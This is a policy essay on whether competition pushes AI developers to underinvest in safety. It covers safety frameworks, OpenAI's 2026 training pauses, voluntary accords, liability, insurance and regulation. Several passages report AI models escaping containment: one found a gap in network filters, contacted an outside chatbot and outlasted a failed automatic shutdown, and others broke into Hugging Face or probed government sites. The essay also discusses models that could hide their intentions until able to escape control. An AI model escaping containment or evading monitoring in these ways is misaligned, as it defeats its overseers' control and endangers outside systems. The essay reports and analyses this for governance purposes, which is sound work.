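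The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, which is the average length, a player whose rival always plays safe can expect these winnings:

| The player's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe move was enough to win the prize, and it was almost as profitable at 90% as at 60%.

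The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In a simple version of the analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind also raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

This last result gives the paper its title, but it is fragile. It barely passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and fails it (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that they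 panic when they fall behind.

A game with small stakes can show that such copying happens even among people with no particular taste for risk, but not how strongly a company with a board, regulators and billions of dollars to lose would be tempted to do it. Every player had a rival, so the experiment also doesn't show how people would have behaved without one. Because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes catastrophe a public problem.

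### Companies' own risk tiers

AI companies set their own risk tiers in their safety frameworks, based on a model's dangerous abilities. A company tests its models during development. If a model reaches a tier's threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, that tier's safeguards must be in place before release and sometimes before training continues. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

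The three best-known frameworks have similar structures:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Tiers | Numbered AI Safety Levels | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, separate for each danger |
| Example of a threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance (Critical) | The model greatly helps people with few resources to cause mass casualties |
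| What it triggers | Filters against misuse and stronger protection of the weights | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A level of security for the weights, and a review of the evidence for safety before release |

These tiers have had practical effects. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a model whose hacking ability made it the first that the company has rated Critical.

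But the companies write the tiers themselves and can change them. About a week before Anthropic applied the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against certain employees who already had access to the systems handling them. The change may have been reasonable, since insiders are very hard to stop, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

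Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised in its policy to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The third version replaced that promise with a list of measures the company would take by itself and a list of measures it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also took on new duties, including publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

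In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and chose to handle it through its usage rules. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework and said more about models that might resist human control. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the Californian and European laws on frontier AI.

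### What if a rival is less careful?

All three companies have written exceptions for this case. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge what it is doing, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival, which it describes as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

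Anthropic included a similar exception in a footnote to its October 2024 policy and promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the exception. Google DeepMind presents some of the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

The argument for these exceptions is that one company's caution may achieve little. If criminals can get instructions for a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, they don't need to get past OpenAI's filters, which still inconvenience honest biologists. This argument is fairly strong for misuse but weak for loss of control, because each uncontrolled model adds its own danger, however careless other developers have been.

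The exceptions also make one company's safeguards depend on another's, much as players in the experiment copied their rivals. OpenAI's condition that it keep stronger safeguards than its rival slows the resulting decline but doesn't stop it. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's were at 80 when a competitor released a dangerous model at 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet that condition. A third company with a similar exception could then drop to 32. The requirement not to add to the overall risk ought to prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether its plans meet that requirement.

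### How well do companies keep their promises?

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

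A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well without saying how, so the scores measure openness as much as conduct. A company that writes good documents can also score higher than its conduct warrants. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025, and a year later its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from omitting practices that some competitor has already adopted. Hardly any company gave a number for how much risk it would tolerate or named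 the capabilities at which it would pause development.

The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for tighter control of AI, covers both companies' documents and their conduct. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution about the grades, but the other two studies also place Anthropic and OpenAI near the top.

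Google broke its promise to publish safety reports when it released significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety information, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaching its commitments. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days for checks that had once taken months, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

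Safety budgets would be better evidence than any of these, since under-investment should show up in them, but no frontier developer publishes one that outsiders could compare with its rivals'. The most specific promise came from OpenAI, which in 2023 pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

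In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a new system for monitoring its models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company will not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But OpenAI hasn't said how much of its computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

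*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report from 千龙网, says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after its models broke into outside systems during tests. It is hard to tell whether this was a large change without knowing how many people worked on safety before.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The clearest evidence of restraint is that OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026.

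OpenAI paused some training in August because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be the company's first to reach the Critical level. Its 2025 framework had said that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. It wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some training of Astra continued in environments that met the new standard.

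OpenAI slowed down alone, while its main rival, Anthropic, publicly refused to. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In a simple prisoner's dilemma, neither company would stop. OpenAI's behaviour better fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that sees enough danger gains by slowing for a while, whatever its rival does.

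The pause probably had motives besides fear of catastrophe. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If frontier researchers are scarce and care about safety, a company that ignores safety will find it harder to compete, an effect the race models omit.

The September pause began after a model escaped containment again. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the training environment's network filters and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the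 run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rules OpenAI had announced in August require staff to pause a run immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

This pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools, and it lasted until 1 October. Customers could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

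The time produced some security improvements. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, exposing weaknesses that another model might otherwise have found during training.

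Both pauses followed an accident, though, and a framework is supposed to require safeguards before one. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company slowed down only once the danger was public. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a danger that had not yet become a public embarrassment.

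### Did rivals gain?

No public figures show how many customers or researchers OpenAI lost by pausing. The company has said its decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an OpenAI post. But Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had launched Astra by early September, and that demand was so high it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that is short of computing power gives up less by pausing, since it can use the chips this frees to serve customers.

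Investors do not seem to have been alarmed either. During the second pause, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might exceed $2 trillion, but the difference is not good evidence that the pauses lowered OpenAI's valuation.

By Gan's figure, a year's lead improves a developer's odds against a rival 2.5-fold. If the two pauses delayed OpenAI by 25 days, that figure implies that a rival's odds improved by about 6%. The true delay may have been longer, because the largest run stayed on hold after the August pause ended. A company of this size can probably tolerate a delay of a few weeks. Pausing for six months of testing would be a much harder decision, and no frontier developer has yet stopped for that long.

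In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They asked the US government to support international work on ways for everyone to slow down together. The signatories could see their employers' incentives firsthand, but they chose to sign, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

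In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Copying a rival's safety commitment is more helpful than the copying found in the experiment. It also carried a legal risk, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that the exchange helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

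### Agreements without penalties

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks on frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
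- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though it mentions that laws might eventually codify these measures. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

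Gan objected that the accord sets no limit on speed. The accord's defenders can answer that some accidents have nothing to do with speed. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, and an auditor who had tested it the week before could have found the fault without delaying the training run by even a day. Such an audit uses little computing power, so a company that allows one gives up almost no advantage to its rivals.

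That answer is convincing for faults that are quick to fix. But when an auditor finds a fault that would take three months to repair, the company again faces pressure to keep up with its competitors. The accord sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the company to stop training in the meantime.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The document has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

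The promise to share alerts may be more useful than the promise to test, since a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped can fix the same weakness in its own systems. The testing promise is weak because each company can decide when testing is appropriate. Companies that want to keep racing can also decline to sign the Paris Call, which does not protect signatories from them.

OpenAI now says that voluntary action by companies is not enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change the incentives and help monitor developers, alongside joint action by the companies. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to document the case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In its latest proposal, the company calls for shared capability limits that no developer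 could pass until it had shown that its safeguards worked. It has not yet said where the limits should be or what would count as adequate proof.

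## Can liability and insurance correct the incentive?

The Trump administration wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI companies careful. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The economic argument for liability is that a firm will take every precaution worth its cost if it has to pay for all the harm it causes, so officials don't need to identify those precautions.

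In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers liability because it makes developers pay for the externality itself. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who thought tort law (the law on compensating people for wrongful harm) should mostly fill gaps until regulators took over.

### Negligence and strict liability

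Under negligence, a firm pays for the harm its activity causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

In theory, a court decides negligence by asking whether another precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that in practice, courts mostly compare the firm with the rest of its industry. If no frontier developer runs a certain test, a developer that skips it will probably not look negligent, even if the test would have been well worth its cost. Strict liability avoids this problem because a firm pays for the harm it causes regardless of what its competitors do.

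Strict liability also affects whether a firm releases a model at all. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but releasing its model would still cause $300 million of expected harm and earn $200 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $100 million and holds the model back.

### The judgment-proof problem

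Liability deters a firm less when a disaster would cost more than the firm owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society. But a developer with $500 billion in assets can pay for only a tenth of the damage, so under strict liability the precaution is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it.

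Compulsory insurance could change the firm's decision. If the law required $2 trillion of cover and insurers charged according to the risk, the precaution would cut the firm's premium by $2 billion. The firm would also risk its own assets, because the disaster would cost more than the policy paid.

| Compulsory cover | Saving on premium | Saving on the firm's own expected loss | Total value to the firm |
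|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.52 billion |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The firm breaks even at $500 billion of cover. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion from commercial insurers, and all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to pay unexpected claims for everything they cover, so nobody could sell the $2 trillion policy.

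The premium also falls only if the insurer can see that the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise, the firm pays the same whether or not it takes the precaution. Insurance can then create what economists call moral hazard. The firm has less reason to take precautions because it has none of its own money at stake in any disaster small enough for the policy to cover in full.

Critics of negligence liability tend to overlook how strongly it can reward precaution. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. Under negligence, a firm that takes it has been careful and owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway, so it avoids the whole 0.3% chance of losing $500 billion. That is worth $1.5 billion to the firm, enough to justify the cost. But this works only if the court knows that the precaution exists and counts its absence as careless, which is a lot to expect with a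 technology this new.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The central idea of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that if a firm would be unable to pay for a catastrophe, courts could make it pay more for the smaller accidents that come before one. Compensation would be impossible in the scenarios that account for most of the expected harm from AI, so Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a developer narrowly avoided something far worse.

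Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* discusses an AI system used by a drug company. The system reveals that it is not pursuing its users' goals while it is still unable to do catastrophic harm. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover the harm that occurred but not the risk the companies took.

In the example above, $4.5 trillion of the damage would go unpaid. If near misses are 30 times as likely as the disaster, a court can make up the difference by charging $150 billion for each one, which the firm can afford. If near misses are only five times as likely, the charge rises to $900 billion and the firm is judgment-proof again. With these numbers, the charges can make up the full difference only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the disaster.

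Weil accepts this limit, writing that the scheme can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely incidents. A model that hides its intentions until it can act decisively might never cause a small incident.

Developers might also learn to prevent small harms without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a company could train a model to stop making small, visible intrusions into other systems without removing its underlying tendency to intrude. In a LessWrong post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil answers that the formula for punitive damages should depend on how closely the two risks are correlated. If the measures that prevent the small harm would barely reduce the risk of the large one, the punitive damages should be small. That is right in principle, but a judge and jury would have to estimate how much a change in training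 affects the probability of an event that has never happened.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of near miss Weil had in mind. Under current US law, punitive damages for it would probably be small. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million, punitive damages would usually have to stay below $100 million, a tiny sum for OpenAI. The best counterargument rests on a 1993 case in which the same court upheld an award that was a much higher multiple of the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. A court could apply that reasoning to AI, but doing so would extend it considerably.

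Liability also cannot easily cover the risks labs create by racing each other. If one lab releases a breakthrough and its rivals respond by cutting their testing, the first lab has made a disaster elsewhere more likely. Weil concedes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that holding the first lab responsible for this would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

### Making developers buy insurance

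Weil's wider plan, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. There is some evidence that such requirements work. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds to cover environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms with poor records, and pollution fell sharply. The largest fifth of firms did not change their production, presumably because they could already pay for the damage they caused. Frontier developers are more like those large firms than the ones that left.

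Trout, who works for an AI insurer, examined whether insurance would make frontier developers safer and was surprised to find that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay damages in full) was not the main problem. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion in damages, though many AI start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were doubtful cases in 2025, but their valuations have since grown so much that either could probably raise the money.

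That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which Trout chose because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover. No developer could pay the full damages from a $5 trillion disaster, and neither could the insurance industry. Trout's finding is therefore better understood as evidence of the limits of insurance than as evidence that developers could pay for a catastrophe.

Trout thinks insurance could do more about other causes of under-investment. Developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals. Companies also share a reputation, which one accident like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island could ruin, so each has too little reason to protect it. An insurer that covered every leading developer would gain from research that made any of them safer. It could also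 inspect its customers and refuse cover to those that ignored its advice.

Whether this happens depends on the terms of the requirement. Trout compares two versions:

| | The worse requirement | The better requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for weapons or critical infrastructure |
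| How much | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell | Any insurer, including one owned by the developer | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and none owned by a single developer |

Under the worse version, large companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, and nobody would spend much on studying catastrophic risks. Under the better version, the market might not supply the cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. Cyber insurance usually costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. Trout expects few or no insurers to sell cover above about $500 million.

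Trout proposes that governments push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, insurers would have to form a joint pool and sell them cover at a higher price. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know more about the technology than any insurance company does, and it would return any surplus to those members.

Even the better version has little effect through the price of coverage. In the $5 trillion example, a $2 billion policy would make the precaution worth only $2 million more to the firm. Almost all the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, which would make the insurer something like a private regulator. Its rules would also need to be combined with strict liability. Trout warns that under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry could limit its losses by keeping industry standards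 low, because courts judge each firm by those standards.

### What happened with nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. The Act now provides for three layers of payment:

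- The operator buys $500 million of cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
- If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
- Beyond that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

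The Act also directs claims to the operator's insurance, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. After a serious accident, the operator can't avoid paying by arguing that it took reasonable care.

According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe. Its ratings match those of the government regulator and the industry's safety body fairly well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. An official report had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

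This supports the view that insurers can price a rare disaster without much data. But premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the 1-in-400 figure may partly reflect caution rather than knowledge. Government inspectors were also in the plants, so it is difficult to say how much safety the insurers added.

The largest Price-Anderson payout so far, about $71 million, followed the Three Mile Island accident. A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion (more than $60 billion), and the operator could pay it only with government help. The cap therefore leaves part of the risk with the public, which critics call a subsidy. Defenders reply that the nuclear industry would not have developed without it. Trout adds that a high enough cap barely weakens incentives, since firms would take much the same precautions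 against a $16 billion loss as against a larger one. This is plausible for the owner of a power station, who would be ruined either way, but less so for an AI developer worth $1 trillion.

The second layer is the most useful one to copy, because it gives every operator a stake in its rivals' safety. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2025, under which the other frontier firms would pay whatever damages the responsible firm could not. Suppose six developers, each with $500 billion in assets, belonged to such a pool. The $1 billion precaution would be worth $0.5 billion to each of them and $3 billion to the group, so they would have reason to insist that the first firm take it and even to share the cost. They would need the right to inspect one another, but inspections might expose trade secrets and would need protection from antitrust law. The pool would also be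 least able to pay when victims needed it, because a catastrophe caused by one company's AI would probably cause the other companies' share prices to collapse.

### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers usually start with small policies and offer larger ones as they learn from claims what to charge. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that this will work for AI, because the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months and past claims will soon be out of date. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having accidents at once. But three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business uses of AI, so a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

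They propose that insurers price policies by testing the AI systems, much as cyber insurers hire people to try to break into a customer's network. They expect that, with enough cooperation, insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030. The report's lead author is the same Trout, and several of its contributors work for insurers or AI developers, so some of them stand to gain from this market. For the worst risks, even they look beyond ordinary policies to a developers' mutual, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

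Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a careful frontier developer from a careless one. Trout replies that a crude price is still useful. A premium based only on how widely a company deploys its models would not reward better testing, but it would discourage the company from expanding too fast. An insurer can also demand specific safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. These answers are reasonable, but a crude price gives a developer no financial reason to take the $1 billion precaution.

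Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not imagined. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They then paid out $32.5 billion and withdrew much of the cover, and at Chicago's O'Hare airport the price per dollar insured rose more than 275-fold. Trout points out that governments did not foresee the attacks either. But an insurer's mistake can spread the damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct losses could cost several trillion dollars in output if insurers suddenly withdrew and businesses without cover stopped operating.

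Many current policies neither include nor exclude AI, so insurers may be covering risks they have not charged for. Some have begun to exclude AI explicitly. This leaves businesses exposed, but it may also be a step towards proper cover. Cyber insurance developed similarly, with insurers removing cyber risk from general policies and selling separate cover for it.

Insurers and courts cannot compensate for some harms, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to collect damages. Trout suggests that the government could still charge developers a premium for such risks, even though it could never pay a claim. The premium would work as a tax on risk. In the $5 trillion example, a correctly set tax would fall by $5 billion when the firm took the precaution, which equals the precaution's value to society.

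This tax is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on how much a firm or insurer can pay, but officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and how much each precaution reduces it. If they put the reduction at 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, taking the precaution would lower the tax by only $0.5 billion, and the firm would skip it. A free government guarantee would be worse, because it would protect developers from the cost of a disaster without requiring anything in return.

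### Proving the cause in Europe

A victim also has to show who caused the harm. If a terrorist releases a virus after consulting two chatbots and a textbook, a court may struggle to determine which of them made the attack possible, and the developers will blame the terrorist.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims. It would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of a safety duty caused the AI's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators.

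The EU revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new version applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products at no less than €70 million, but the new one does not.

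The directive should help someone injured by a faulty medical AI, but it is less suited to catastrophes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for business, or loss of personal data files. If an AI agent shut down a port for a month, the shipping companies would have to rely on other laws. The directive probably wouldn't cover a model that escaped during training either, because its developer would not yet have put it on the market. Countries may also exempt manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which helps developers who don't fully understand their own models.

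### American bills

It isn't clear that existing US law would hold anyone responsible for what a rogue agent does. The main hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to establish when the agent acted on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for, today's law may leave nobody liable. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using its model. The administration prefers existing law to new rules, an approach that depends on courts answering these questions well, probably after the harm has occurred.

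Several proposals would widen liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third-party suits matter for catastrophic risk because most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

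The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a business facing a claim for misusing or modifying a system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. This condition helps a little with the judgment-proof problem, because victims of a bankrupt developer could still pursue the business. But few businesses that use AI could pay for a catastrophe either.

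*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes another draft that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers but would also displace state AI laws. Senate negotiators have separately discussed a duty of care for AI firms.

A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead limit developers' liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice, and developers would have to be open about how their systems work. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly, NBC News reported. Lummis's office argued that unlimited legal risk discourages innovation. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a tool whose output a trained person checks before anyone relies on it, but not very persuasive for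 a model that breaks into a hospital's network, where no professional would catch the mistake.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They may find some common ground with the administration, which already says it wants developers to pay.

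## What powers should a regulator have over frontier models?

Lawsuits come after harm has occurred, and the company responsible for a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage. A regulator can act earlier if legislators give it the power. Its powers could range from keeping a list of developers to ordering a developer to shut down a model.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for strong powers. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly through theft or imitation. They recommended setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and enforcing the standards, possibly through licences.

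### Registration, plans and incident reports

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. The July version, which Trahan proposed revising in November, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

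| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
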